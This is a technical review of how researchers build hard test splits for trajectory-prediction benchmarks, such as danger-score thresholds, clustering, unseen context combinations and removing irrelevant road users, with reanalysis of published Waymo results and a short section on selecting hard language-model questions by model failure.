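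*FEND* (2023) reports the same reversal. Its network, which was of the same type, had a lower error on the top 1% of cases by Kalman error than on the next few per cent. The paper concludes that Kalman errors cannot show how hard a sample is for a neural network. That seems too strong, because the top 1% in Makansi and colleagues' test still had almost three times the average error. Kalman error can separate easy cases from hard ones, but it is less reliable for ranking the hardest cases, which are the ones a hard split needs.

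Tests with the same Kalman difficulty can differ in how hard they are for a model. *LongComp* describes two test sets that were each about 20% harder than their validation sets by this measure. The model's errors were 5.0% higher than on familiar data when the test set contained new combinations of familiar situations, and 14.7% higher when it contained situations missing from training. The Kalman filter does not learn from the training set, so its error can't reflect what the training set lacks.

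A large error can also come from movement that nobody could have foreseen. In one case, Makansi and colleagues' method failed to predict that a pedestrian would suddenly stop and turn back. If the pedestrian's earlier movement gave no sign of this, a better model would not have predicted it either. Kalman difficulty doesn't distinguish such cases from turns that a good model could have learned to predict.

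### Using the recorded future

Kalman difficulty measures how far a forecast is from the recorded future, so it requires that future. *SafeShift*'s main score also uses the recorded future, both to score the recording and for the other road users' paths in the counterfactual step. Only the version of this score that extends everyone's path at constant speed doesn't need the recorded future, so Stoler and colleagues can give that version to a prediction model as an input.

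Researchers divide a dataset after recording it, so they can use how a scene ended to decide where it goes. Suppose 100 scenes begin the same way, with a cyclist drifting towards the middle of the lane, and in 20 of them the cyclist then turns across a car's path. The best forecast from that beginning is a 20% chance of a turn. A rule based on the outcome could put those 20 scenes in the test set and leave the other 80 for training. A model trained on the 80 would learn that such cyclists never turn, and would then do badly on a test in which they always do. Part of the poor result would come from the split itself, because it separated scenes that looked the same when the model had to make its prediction.

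*LongComp* reduces this problem by grouping road users only by what they and their neighbours did before the forecast began, so scenes with the same beginning stay together. The recorded future still affects which groups go into the test set, because those with the highest average Kalman difficulty are chosen, but it can't separate two road users within a group. The method also trains the model to estimate the Kalman error from past movement, because a car on the road could use that estimate but would never have the measured value.

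### Failure of current models

Questions about law or documents have no equivalent of time to collision, so researchers often define a hard question as one that current models get wrong. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) does this for 6,232 problems about applying written rules, such as calculating federal tax or an airline's baggage fee. Three language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) tried every problem twice, and each time had to translate the rules and facts into a computer program that would calculate the answer. If any of the six attempts failed, the problem became a candidate for the hard set. People then removed unclear problems, and the team kept 251 of the rest for testing and returned the others to the training data.

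A single failure is weak evidence that a question is hard. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 equally hard questions. It will fail about 500 of them on the first run. If a researcher calls those 500 the hard set, the model's score on them is 0% for that run, but it will get about 50% of them right on a rerun without having improved.

In general, if qᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, the expected rerun score on questions that the model failed once is

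Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

If questions are chosen because a model failed them, its expected score on a second run is zero only if it always fails every question it can fail. The more its answers vary between runs, the more its score will rise without any improvement in the model. Luck matters even more if a question counts as hard after any one failure in six attempts. If every attempt had a 90% chance of success on every question, 47% of the questions would still have at least one failure, and the models would score 90% on that "hard" set the next time.

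In *DEONTICBENCH*, o3 scored 90.8% on the hard baggage problems when the prompt included worked examples, although its own failures had helped to choose the set. Without the examples, it scored 18.5%, so the wording of the prompt also has a large effect on which problems seem hard. Another filter favoured o3, because *DEONTICBENCH* kept a problem only if a procedure based on o3 had produced a working program with the right answer within two attempts. The benchmark therefore leaves out problems that o3 repeatedly failed, and the hard set contains problems that at least one model sometimes failed.

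Choosing test cases that a model failed can also distort comparisons between models. Two equally good models might each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with 20 failures in common. On a test made of the first model's failures, the second will get 80% right. The first will get 0% if it fails the same questions again, and will look far worse. A test made of the second model's failures would favor the first instead.

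The scores in *DEONTICBENCH* are weak evidence of such a bias. GPT-5.1, which was not used to select the hard problems, beat the newer GPT-5.2, which was, in 12 of 15 comparisons across five problem types and three ways of prompting. But the margins of error were often 10 to 19 points either way, and GPT-5.1 may be better at these tasks. On the baggage problems with worked examples, however, the three models used for selection had the three highest scores. Comparing the same models on the full benchmark and on the hard set would show whether the selection changed their ranking.

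A stricter rule makes it less likely that a question is classed as hard by chance. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,250 questions that a model has to answer by searching a collection of 800 documents. The test set has 500 questions, including 100 that the paper describes as beyond any current model, which are meant to keep the benchmark useful as models improve. The selection rule was slightly looser than that, admitting questions that at most 10% of 16 models, meaning no more than one, had answered correctly. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, no more than one would succeed only about 0.03% of the time, so very few questions could have been selected through bad luck alone.

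The best system must still have answered some of the 100 reserved questions, because it scored 82.2% on the full test set and a system that failed all of them could score at most 80%. It probably answered more of them than the 2.2-point difference suggests, unless it got nearly everything else right. Part of the reason may be that the ranking of the 16 models used strict text matching, while the final scores came from a language model that accepted different wordings of the same answer.

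People who received the right pages answered 99.4% of the test questions correctly, so almost all the questions, including the reserved ones, had findable answers. People using the same search tool as the best system also scored 82.2%, but they often got different questions right. Agreement on which questions were answered correctly, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.24 between people and that system and about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy. A set chosen from some models' failures will therefore tend to be hard for other models too, which reduces the bias between models. However, such a set is a poor basis for comparing models with people, because people's weaknesses had no influence on the selection.

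Selection by failure uses no weights and needs no theory of what makes a question hard. However, the choice of models, prompts, number of attempts and number of failures required is arbitrary, and the result goes out of date as models improve. The method also needs the right answers, so for traffic it would use the recorded future, as Kalman difficulty does.

If an answer key is wrong, good models will fail the question every time, so repeated runs won't expose the mistake. On the hard yes-or-no housing-law questions in *DEONTICBENCH*, all eight general-purpose models scored between 17 and 32 when they answered directly. Random guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common. Scores that low can't be bad luck, so the models must be consistently making the same mistakes, or some of the official answers must be wrong. In the document benchmark, human review of questions that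 nobody had answered correctly found faults. The team replaced under 1% of the questions, mostly because of typing errors, and broadened the accepted answers for under 5%. Checking every item by hand would be slow for thousands of questions but is manageable for a hard set of 251.

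## How are the held-out cases chosen?

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro and colleagues describe a hard split as two functions, one applied after the other. If S is the set of all scenarios in a dataset, then

c : S → E, followed by f : E → {seen, unseen}

Here c is the characterisation function, E is the set of possible descriptions, such as danger scores or types of road, and f is the splitting function. The seen scenarios are for training and validation, and the unseen ones are for testing.

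Either function can change while the other stays the same. With the same danger scores, a researcher could hold out the top 15% of scenarios or a random half of the top 30%. Whether a scenario is held out also depends on the rest of the dataset, because a score of 12 may be in the top 15% of one dataset but not of another. Adding recordings can move existing scenarios across the cutoff, so two teams can only compare results if they use the same list of scenarios.

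| Method | What c gives each case | What f holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A score | Every case above a cut-off |
| Clusters | A group of similar cases | Whole groups |
| Combinations | Two group labels | Certain pairs of labels |
| Maximum distance | A position relative to all other cases | One case and its nearest neighbours |
| Altered inputs | A count of irrelevant road users | The highest counts, with those road users removed |

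Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks from the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. EgoSafeShift uses a threshold, Environments uses clusters, and BackgroundAgents alters the inputs. Each benchmark uses 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A random split with the same proportions serves as a comparison.

### Thresholds

To make a threshold split, a researcher sorts the scenarios by score, moves the top share to the test set, then shuffles the rest and divides them into training and validation sets. In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues hold out the top 20% of about 170,000 scenarios, which gives roughly 35,000 for testing and 135,000 for training and validation. EgoSafeShift, which scores danger from the recording car's point of view, holds out the top 15%.

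The score can be anything that ranks cases. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, hold out the longest 10% or so of sentences in a text collection, so every test sentence is longer than any in training. They also try holding out the sentences that contain at least one of the rarest words.

A percentage cut-off produces a test set of the same size however calm the traffic is. When Navarro, Duan and colleagues scored three driving datasets with their toolkit, only Waymo had many scenarios with scores above 10, and most scores in Argoverse 2 were very low. The top 15% of Argoverse 2 would therefore probably make a milder test than the top 15% of Waymo, although scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

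A single cut-off can also fill the test set with one type of road user. A cut-off on Kalman difficulty, for example, tends to select cars. The toolkit can divide each measurement into percentile bands separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It uses the bands to label road users, but a researcher could also hold out the top band of each type.

### Clusters

Clustering doesn't need a ranking from easy to hard, only a way to measure how similar two cases are. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, divided the Argoverse driving dataset in four steps:

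1. Describe each recording with 21 numbers, such as how sharply the lane bends and where its boundaries are.
2. Reduce the 21 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between recordings.
3. Sort the recordings into ten groups with k-means. This algorithm places ten centres, assigns each recording to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
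4. Hold out three groups for testing, and divide the other seven at random into training and validation sets in the ratio 8 to 2.

The result was 143,202 recordings for training, 35,800 for validation and 66,412 for testing.

K-means assigns every recording to its nearest centre, so the ten groups can't overlap when plotted, whatever the data look like. Two recordings on either side of a border may be almost identical. Ye and colleagues plotted the groups and took the lack of overlap as a sign that the method had worked. Their procedure also has no step that makes the held-out groups harder or more dangerous than the others. When Stoler and colleagues applied it to Waymo data for comparison, the recorded paths of road users ran into each other slightly less often in the held-out groups than in the validation set.

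The Environments benchmark groups scenarios by road layout alone. Navarro and colleagues turn each map into a network of connected points. They then describe the network by how heat would spread through it over time, which lets them compare maps of different sizes. A clustering algorithm starts with each map in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until ten remain.

To decide which groups to hold out, they use the silhouette score, which for a single map is

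(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the map's average distance from the other maps in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the map sits in a tight group far from the rest, and a score near 0 means that it lies on a border. Navarro and colleagues hold out the groups with the highest scores.

This rule favours simple roads. Complicated city junctions differ in many ways and so tend to form loose groups, while the long straight corridors that fill most of the test set are much alike. The Environments test is therefore unfamiliar, but it is not the hardest one available. A basic model given only the recording car's past movement had a final error about 5% lower on the held-out roads than on the validation set. A researcher who wanted difficult roads could keep the same groups and hold out those with the highest average Kalman difficulty.

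Cases can also be grouped by place. Poh and colleagues drew regions on the maps of four cities and assigned each region to training, validation or testing. They wanted to test unfamiliar places rather than difficult ones, so they gave each set parts of every city and some of the junctions, roundabouts and drop-off zones. The share of test scenes within 4 metres of a training scene fell from 89.6% to 0.2%. But whole regions are hard to balance, and Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from 33.5% to 55.6%.

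Unintended differences can be much larger. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, studied models that predict ship movements. They split Danish waters along a line of longitude and held out the western side. Passenger ships made up 34.1% of the examples in the east but 5.5% in the west, while the share of fishing vessels rose from 13.4% to 36.1%. A worse score in the west could therefore come from the new waters or from the different mix of ships.

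The increase in error could also come from how a model represents location. In a similar split of waters off Texas, one model's average error after an hour rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres. That model picks longitude from a fixed list of narrow bands, and 99.9% of the test examples lay in bands absent from its training data. The error of a model that uses positions relative to the ship rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres.

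### Combinations

A model may have trained on many left turns and on many cyclists approaching from the side, but never on both at once. *LongComp* tests models on such unseen combinations. Stoler and colleagues give each road user an "ego" context (its own movement, its lane, and nearby signs and lights) and a "social" context (the positions, speeds and types of the road users around it).

The ego context starts as 346 numbers and the social context as 1,443. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and approximately rebuild it, reduces each list to 16 numbers. K-means then forms 11 ego groups and 11 social groups, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

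In the open-world setting, some contexts are missing from training altogether. Stoler and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Calculate the average Kalman difficulty of the road users in each context.
2. Hold out everyone in the most difficult ego context, whatever their social context, and everyone in the most difficult social context, whatever their ego context.
3. Repeat with the next most difficult contexts until the test set is large enough.
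4. Divide the remaining road users at random into training and validation sets.

The closed-world setting uses the same steps, except that half of each held-out context's pairings go back to the training side. Every context then appears in training, and only certain combinations are new.

The grid below shows both settings with three invented contexts of each kind. In this example, starting a left turn is the hardest ego context, and a cyclist approaching from the side is the hardest social context.

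| | Nobody near | Car ahead | Cyclist from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving straight on** | Training | Training | Open-world test only |
| **Slowing for a junction** | Training | Training | Test in both |
| **Starting a left turn** | Open-world test only | Test in both | Test in both |

The open-world test contains five of the nine combinations, and the training data have no left turns and no cyclists from the side. In the closed-world setting, the two cells marked "open-world test only" go back into training. (Half of three pairings isn't a whole number, so one from each context goes back.) The model can then learn about left turns from examples with nobody near the car, and about cyclists from examples where the car drives straight on, but it sees the two together only in the test. With 11 contexts of each kind there are 121 combinations, and one round of the open-world procedure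 holds out 21 of them.

The *LongComp* groups had silhouette scores from 0.31 to 0.50, which Stoler and colleagues consider reasonably well structured. At those scores, road users near the border of one group can still closely resemble those in the next, so some road users in an "unseen" context will have near neighbours in the training data.

### Maximum distance

Another approach is to make the training and test sets as different as possible, without deciding in advance how they should differ. Søgaard and colleagues measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other set.

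Finding the best split exactly is impractical. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 test examples from only 100, and no known method finds the best choice quickly in every case. Søgaard and colleagues therefore approximate it by picking one example at random, holding out its k nearest neighbours as the test set, and using the rest for training and validation. They do this five times and average the results. A ball tree, an index that groups nearby examples together, speeds up the neighbour search.

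How close this comes to the maximum depends on the example picked. Suppose there are 100 sentences, one of each length from 1 to 100 words, and only length matters. A test set of ten that starts from the longest sentence would contain lengths 91 to 100, and its Wasserstein distance from the training set would be 50 words. A test set that starts from the 50-word sentence would contain lengths 46 to 55, and the distance would be only 25 words. The model would also have trained on both shorter and longer sentences, so the test would be much easier.

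The method works for any data with a measure of distance, even if nobody has a theory of what makes a case difficult. However, the test set depends on what the measure captures. If the measure mainly captures vocabulary, the test set will consist of sentences about an unusual subject, which may be easy to understand.

### Altered inputs

Hagenus and colleagues list changing the test inputs and re-dividing the data as separate ways to work on a model's robustness. The BackgroundAgents benchmark does both to test whether a model can ignore road users who have no effect on the car recording the data.

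The benchmark uses labels from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Five people viewed each 20-second Waymo recording and marked every road user who influenced the recording car's driving. A road user needed only one vote to count as relevant, because wrongly removing a relevant one would be worse than keeping an irrelevant one. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted as relevant, and 24% of those had just one vote. Roelofs and colleagues then removed the irrelevant road users by marking their positions as missing. The car's recorded path stays the same, so a good model's forecast should hardly change.

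Navarro and colleagues count the irrelevant road users in each scenario and hold out the 15% of scenarios with the most. They then remove these road users from the held-out scenarios but not from the training scenarios. The test scenarios therefore come from more crowded settings than the training scenarios, and they also lack irrelevant road users. Testing the same model on the held-out scenarios with these road users left in would separate the two effects.

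Removing "irrelevant" road users can also remove useful information. If the recording car was at the back of a queue, the labellers had to mark only the car directly in front. Deleting the cars further ahead hides the braking that is about to reach the back of the queue, so a change in the model's forecast would be justified.

Crowded scenes also rarely have the highest danger scores. Only about 2% of the BackgroundAgents test scenarios are also in the EgoSafeShift test set, compared with the 15% expected by chance. This is probably because the danger score is divided by the number of road users, so a near miss in a crowd raises the score less. The small overlap means the two benchmarks test different things, but it also suggests that EgoSafeShift may leave dangerous moments in busy places in the training set.

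### The cut-off

A high cut-off makes the test more extreme but leaves fewer cases in it. With 45,000 scenarios, holding out the top 1% gives 450 test cases, while holding out the top 15% gives 6,750. A high cut-off also leaves more of the fairly dangerous scenarios in training for the model to learn from.

Scenarios just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally dangerous, wherever it lies. A researcher who wants a clearer contrast can leave out a band in the middle, for example by testing on the top 10%, training on the bottom 80% and discarding the rest. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, who split their data at a geographical border, similarly dropped every six-hour stretch of movement that crossed it. This removed 37% of their data.

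Fixing the cut-off and the scoring rule before training any models is safest. If researchers try several rules and keep the one that produces the largest gap, the size of the gap is partly a result of their search. Stoler and colleagues compared five versions of the *SafeShift* score and treated a larger rise in collision rate as better. The rises ranged from 104% to 127%, and the version they recommend had the largest. The choice made little difference here, because every version roughly doubled the rate.

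### The validation set

Poh and colleagues gave the validation set its own regions, but in the other driving splits described here, the validation set comes from the same pool as the training set. If it contained the held-out cases, developers would be fitting the model to the test whenever they chose which version to keep. Without those cases, though, they may choose a version that does best on ordinary traffic but not on dangerous traffic.

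Cluster splits can avoid this problem. With ten groups, a researcher could train on seven, use the eighth to choose between versions of the model, and test on the last two. The choice would favour models that cope with unfamiliar roads, and the test roads would still be new. Measuring the gap would require some validation examples from the seven training groups.

### Overlapping scenarios

According to *KEMP* (2022), a paper about a prediction model, Waymo cuts each 20-second recording into nine-second windows that overlap by five seconds, so its scenarios are not independent recordings. If the first window starts at the beginning, the windows cover seconds 0–9, 4–13 and 8–17.

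Ettinger and colleagues chose many recordings for an interaction that happens about ten seconds in. If the interaction is a near miss, the second and third windows contain it and may score high enough for the test set, while the first window ends just before it and may go into training. In that case, the model is tested on predicting seconds 5 to 13 in the second window after training on where everyone went up to second 9, which is the first half of the correct answer.

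*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* probably has test scenarios that overlap with training scenarios, because it assigns scenarios to the two sides individually. The labels for irrelevant road users exist only for Waymo's validation recordings, of which there are about 15,600. Getting 45,000 labelled scenarios from these takes about three nine-second windows per recording, and three windows must overlap because each recording lasts only 20 seconds. In the random split, a test scenario would have a 91% chance of at least one of the other two windows from its recording being in training.

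Overlap between windows from the same recording can make the gap between validation and test performance on a hard split look larger than it should. Validation and training scenarios come from the same pool, so a validation scenario will usually have a near-copy in training. High-scoring windows from one recording are more likely to go into the test set together, so near-copies in the training set would help the model less on the test set than on the validation set.

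The remedy is to assign whole recordings to either the training set or the test set, for instance by ranking them by their highest-scoring window. The calmer windows from a held-out recording can be discarded so that they don't dilute the test. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* also recommends publishing the overlap alongside every random-split score. For these windows, the overlap would be 5/9, or 56%.

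### Dividing by road user

*LongComp* assigns each road user to the training or test set separately, because two people in one scene can be in very different situations. A cyclist who is starting to turn might go into the test set while the car behind goes into training. The model then trains on the same map and traffic lights, and on the first second of the cyclist's movement. It also trains on how the car moved afterwards, and if the car braked sharply, that gives the model some information about what the cyclist did.

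Waymo asks for predictions of up to eight road users per scene. If each road user had an independent 20% chance of being in the test set, 83% of scenes with eight would have road users in both the training and test sets. The real figure is probably lower, because road users in the same scene tend to have some circumstances in common.

Raisi and Nazarzehi Had measured a related problem with ships. They kept all of each ship's data on one side of the split, but 73% of the ships near a test ship were still in the training set. To see whether this helped the model, they restricted each ship's neighbours to those on its own side and compared the result with a control that removed the same number of neighbours at random. The error was 1.2% lower with the restriction than in the control, which is within the noise, and leakage would have made it higher.

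That is only weak reassurance for driving, because the ship model barely used information about neighbouring ships. Removing the component that processes this information did not make its forecasts worse. A car's next few seconds often depend on the people around it, so a driving model could gain more from having seen the same scene in training. Researchers could avoid this problem by dropping every training example from a scene that also contains a test road user.

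### Fitting clusters before the split

Cluster and combination splits have to use the whole dataset to form their groups. This does no harm if the groups only decide which side of the split a case goes to, but it may leak information about the held-out cases if the model also receives the groups, or the numbers behind them, as input. One version of the *LongComp* model takes the 16-number descriptions as input, so Stoler and colleagues trained new autoencoders for it on the training data alone.

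Raisi and Nazarzehi Had tested how much such a leak can matter. One of their models fills gaps in a ship's recorded track using a network of common routes. Building the network from all the data instead of only the training data changed the error by 0.6% or less, no more than the usual variation between training runs. They think this is because ships in the area follow a few busy lanes, so the held-out ships added almost no new routes. The result might be different for fishing boats, which choose their own routes, and checking takes only one more training run.

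## How much worse do driving models look on hard splits?

On a hard split, a driving model can look no worse than usual or more than twice as bad, depending on the measure of error. *SafeShift*, *LongComp* and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* each re-divide the Waymo data and report the gap between validation and test scores. Moving the hardest scenes into the test set widens this gap by making the test set harder and the validation set easier. The gap therefore tends to be larger than the difference between a model's scores on a hard test set and a random one. Two of the studies include a random split, which allows both comparisons, and the comparisons sometimes give different results.

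### Collisions doubled, but displacement error hardly moved

In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues trained two models on each of three splits of about 170,000 scenarios: a random split, a cluster split made with Ye and colleagues' method, and the hard split, made by danger score. The first model, MTR, was then at the top of Waymo's public rankings. The second, A-VRNN, is a recurrent network with much larger errors. The table also gives the collision rate of the recorded paths, which is how often the paths people actually took ran into someone else's by the same measure. All scores give equal weight to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

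| Split | Paths | FDE, validation | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | MTR | 1.58 m | 1.59 m | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Random | A-VRNN | 4.63 m | 4.67 m | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Random | Recorded | | | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Clusters | MTR | 1.50 m | 1.55 m | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Clusters | A-VRNN | 4.59 m | 4.70 m | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| Clusters | Recorded | | | 0.009 | 0.007 |
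| Hard | MTR | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Hard | A-VRNN | 5.26 m | 5.55 m | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Hard | Recorded | | | 0.005 | 0.017 |

On the random split, the models' collision rates changed by less than 2% between validation and test. On the hard split, they rose by 127% for MTR and 136% for A-VRNN, far too much to be due to chance. Collision rates on the hard test set were also higher than on the random test set, by 64% for MTR (0.100 compared with 0.061) and 71% for A-VRNN. So about 30% of MTR's gap between validation and test on the hard split comes from the validation set becoming safer.

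The recorded paths' collision rate more than tripled, from 0.005 on the validation set to 0.017 on the test set. Part of that rise comes from how the scenes were split, because the danger score counts overlaps between recorded paths, so scenes with overlaps tend to go to the test set. Some of those overlaps may be errors in the data. Subtracting the recorded rate from MTR's as a rough correction leaves 0.039 on the validation set and 0.083 on the test set, so MTR's excess over human drivers also roughly doubled.

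MTR and A-VRNN have almost the same collision rate, even though A-VRNN's FDE is more than three times as large. This can happen because FDE scores only the best of a model's paths, while the collision rate covers all of them. A model that spreads its paths widely to cover several possibilities will get a good FDE, but some of its less likely paths will cross other people's. A high collision rate can therefore come from a useful spread of paths as well as from poor modelling of the traffic.

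On the cluster split, which was made without regard to danger, the models' collision rates instead fell by 15% and 21% in the held-out clusters. MTR's displacement error rose by 3%, so the held-out scenes were slightly harder to predict but safer.

### Does the counterfactual step matter?

Stoler and colleagues compared five versions of the danger score. Each uses the recorded paths, paths extended at constant speed, or both. The main results use the version in the last row.

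| Paths used for scoring | FDE, validation | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1.57 m | 1.64 m | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| Everyone's path extended | 1.61 m | 1.55 m | 0.046 | 0.097 |
| Larger of the two scores above | 1.60 m | 1.59 m | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| One path extended at a time | 1.61 m | 1.58 m | 0.044 | 0.099 |
| Larger of "recorded" and "one at a time" | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |

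Scoring the recording alone produced the only test set with a higher FDE than its validation set, by 4%. That test set also had the lowest collision rate. A likely reason is that this score is higher for abrupt and unusual movement in the recorded future, which is hard to predict. A path extended at constant speed depends only on the road user's earlier movement, so a score based on it can mark a scene as dangerous even if everyone then moved as expected.

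The counterfactual step therefore finds scenes in which predicted paths run into more people. The experiment can't show which counterfactual version is best, because the versions' test collision rates differ by only about 3%. It also can't show that these scenes are more dangerous in reality, because the collision rate compares predictions with recordings in which people did react.

### New combinations and new situations

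In *LongComp*, Stoler and colleagues used about 500,000 road users' paths and a small version of MTR. The closed-world test contains new combinations of familiar situations, and the open-world test contains situations missing from training. They sorted the cases into classes by Kalman difficulty, averaged the error within each class, and then averaged the class results. This method keeps the many easy cases from dominating the result and helps to explain why the errors are so much larger than in *SafeShift*.

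| Setting | Measure | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | ADE | 2.11 m | 2.11 m | +0.2% |
| Closed world | FDE | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | +7.8% |
| Closed world | Brier-FDE | 5.12 | 5.47 | +6.9% |
| Open world | ADE | 1.97 m | 2.12 m | +7.8% |
| Open world | FDE | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | +19.0% |
| Open world | Brier-FDE | 4.82 | 5.65 | +17.4% |

Brier-FDE is the final displacement error (FDE) plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave its best path. If the model gave that path a 30% chance, the penalty is 0.49. The paper's headline gaps, 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world, are averages over the three measures. Since most of Brier-FDE is FDE, these averages count the error in final position almost twice. ADE did not change on new combinations of familiar situations.

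Stoler and colleagues take the larger open-world gap as evidence that missing situations are harder for models than new combinations, because Kalman difficulty rose by about the same amount in both settings. But the test errors are close, at 4.99 metres in the closed world and 5.15 in the open world. Much of the difference between the gaps comes from the validation errors, which are 4.63 metres in the closed world and 4.33 in the open world. Measured against the closed-world validation error, the open-world test FDE would be 11% higher rather than 19%. This comparison is also inexact, because the sets contain different road users. *LongComp* doesn't include a random split scored in the same way, which would have provided a common baseline.

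### Four models on three hard splits

Navarro and colleagues compared more models in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, using a smaller set of about 45,000 scenarios. Their four main models are AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR. AutoBot is the smallest, with 1.5 million parameters, and MTR is the largest, with 27.2 million after they cut it to less than half its original size. A fifth model, Naive, receives only the past movement of the car that made the recording, without the map or other road users.

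Each of the five models was trained once on a random split and once on each of the three benchmarks. The table gives the average gap across the models.

| Split | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| EgoSafeShift (most dangerous scenes) | +13.6% | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments (unusual road layouts) | +12.7% | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |
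| BackgroundAgents (crowded scenes, altered) | +23.8% | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |

Excluding Naive, which is too simple to use in a real car, raises the EgoSafeShift gaps to 12.9% for FDE and 30% for collisions. As in *SafeShift*, selecting scenes by danger affects collisions more than displacement. The miss rate barely changed, and MTR's improved from 0.433 to 0.420, so miss rate alone would not show that the models do worse on dangerous scenes.

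MTR's collision rate rose by 28% here, compared with 127% in *SafeShift*. The reason for the gap is unclear because the studies differ in how they define collision and danger and in the number of training scenarios, among other things.

On BackgroundAgents, collisions fell while every displacement measure got worse. Collisions fell at least partly because deleting the irrelevant road users left fewer people in the test scenes to run into. The deletions can't explain all of the rise in displacement error. Naive never receives other road users as input, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts, yet its FDE was 12% higher on the test set. The recording car's movement must be harder to predict in those crowded scenes, even for a model that receives no information about the crowd.

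### The hard test against the random test

The results for individual models depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The next table gives their final displacement errors on EgoSafeShift and the random test set.

| Model | Random test | EgoSafeShift validation | EgoSafeShift test | Change from validation | Change from random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.327 m | 2.113 m | 2.356 m | +11.5% | +1.2% |
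| MTR | 3.323 m | 3.185 m | 3.522 m | +10.6% | +6.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.330 m | 3.832 m | 4.142 m | +8.1% | −4.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.500 m | 2.762 m | 3.348 m | +21.2% | +33.9% |

Wayformer's displacement error was 11.5% higher on the most dangerous scenes than on a random selection of scenes, but that is a difference of only 3 centimetres. SceneTransformer's error was lower on the dangerous scenes than on the random ones. By displacement error, EgoSafeShift is therefore not much harder than the random test for these two models. But the collision rate was 8% higher than on the random test for Wayformer, 13% higher for SceneTransformer and 25% higher for MTR, and it doubled for AutoBot, from 0.016 to 0.032.

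Comparing test error with validation error can also understate a loss. On Environments, Wayformer's FDE was 2.717 metres on the validation set and 2.934 on the test set, which is 8% higher. Compared with the random test set, the error was 26% higher. The gap from validation was smaller because Wayformer had also done badly on the familiar roads.

AutoBot's results need particular caution. Its validation error was higher on EgoSafeShift than on the random split, even though the most dangerous scenes had been moved out of the validation set. Its average displacement error there (2.912 metres) was also larger than its final one (2.762 metres). That is possible but strange, since forecasts usually get worse with time and the other models' average error was between a third and two fifths of their final error. AutoBot may predict roundabout paths that end in roughly the right place, or its implementation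 may be faulty. Either could also affect its collision rate, which is by far the lowest of the five models.

Training each model once per benchmark can't separate the effect of the split from chance variation in training, although Navarro and colleagues write that it means all differences are due to the split. Neural networks start from random numbers and process their examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Training each model three to five times on each split would show how large a difference has to be before it can't be put down to chance.

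### Quality and stability

To compare models across all three benchmarks, Navarro and colleagues reduce the results to two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of Naive on the same benchmark. Stability compares them with the same model's errors on the random split. Both scores use the ratio

ρ = (reference error) / (model's error)

so a value above 1 means that the model did better than the reference. For each error measure, they calculate this ratio on the validation set and on the test set and take the geometric mean, √(ρ_validation · ρ_test). They then average over five measures (ADE, FDE, Brier-FDE, miss rate and collision rate) and finally over the three benchmarks.

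Wayformer's FDE on EgoSafeShift can serve as an example. Naive's errors were 10.961 metres on the validation set and 11.294 on the test set, so Wayformer's quality on this measure is

√((10.961 / 2.113) × (11.294 / 2.356)) = √(5.19 × 4.79) = 4.99

On the random split, Wayformer's own errors were 2.306 and 2.327 metres, so its stability is

√((2.306 / 2.113) × (2.327 / 2.356)) = √(1.091 × 0.988) = 1.04

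Wayformer's error rose by 11.5% from validation to test, yet its stability is above 1, which suggests that it improved under the shift. The score counts the easier validation set in the model's favor, and this outweighs the slightly worse result on the test set. A stability measure that used only the test ratio, 0.988, would be easier to interpret.

Averaging the published scores over the three benchmarks gives the following results.

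| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings by quality and stability are nearly reversed. In eight of the ten possible pairs of models, the one with higher quality has lower stability. One reason is that the same increase in metres is a larger percentage of a small error. On EgoSafeShift, Naive's FDE rose by 33 centimetres, or 3%, while Wayformer's rose by 24 centimetres, or 11.5%. Naive also receives no information about the map or the crowd, so an unfamiliar map or an unusual crowd can't make its predictions worse, but that stability doesn't make the model useful.

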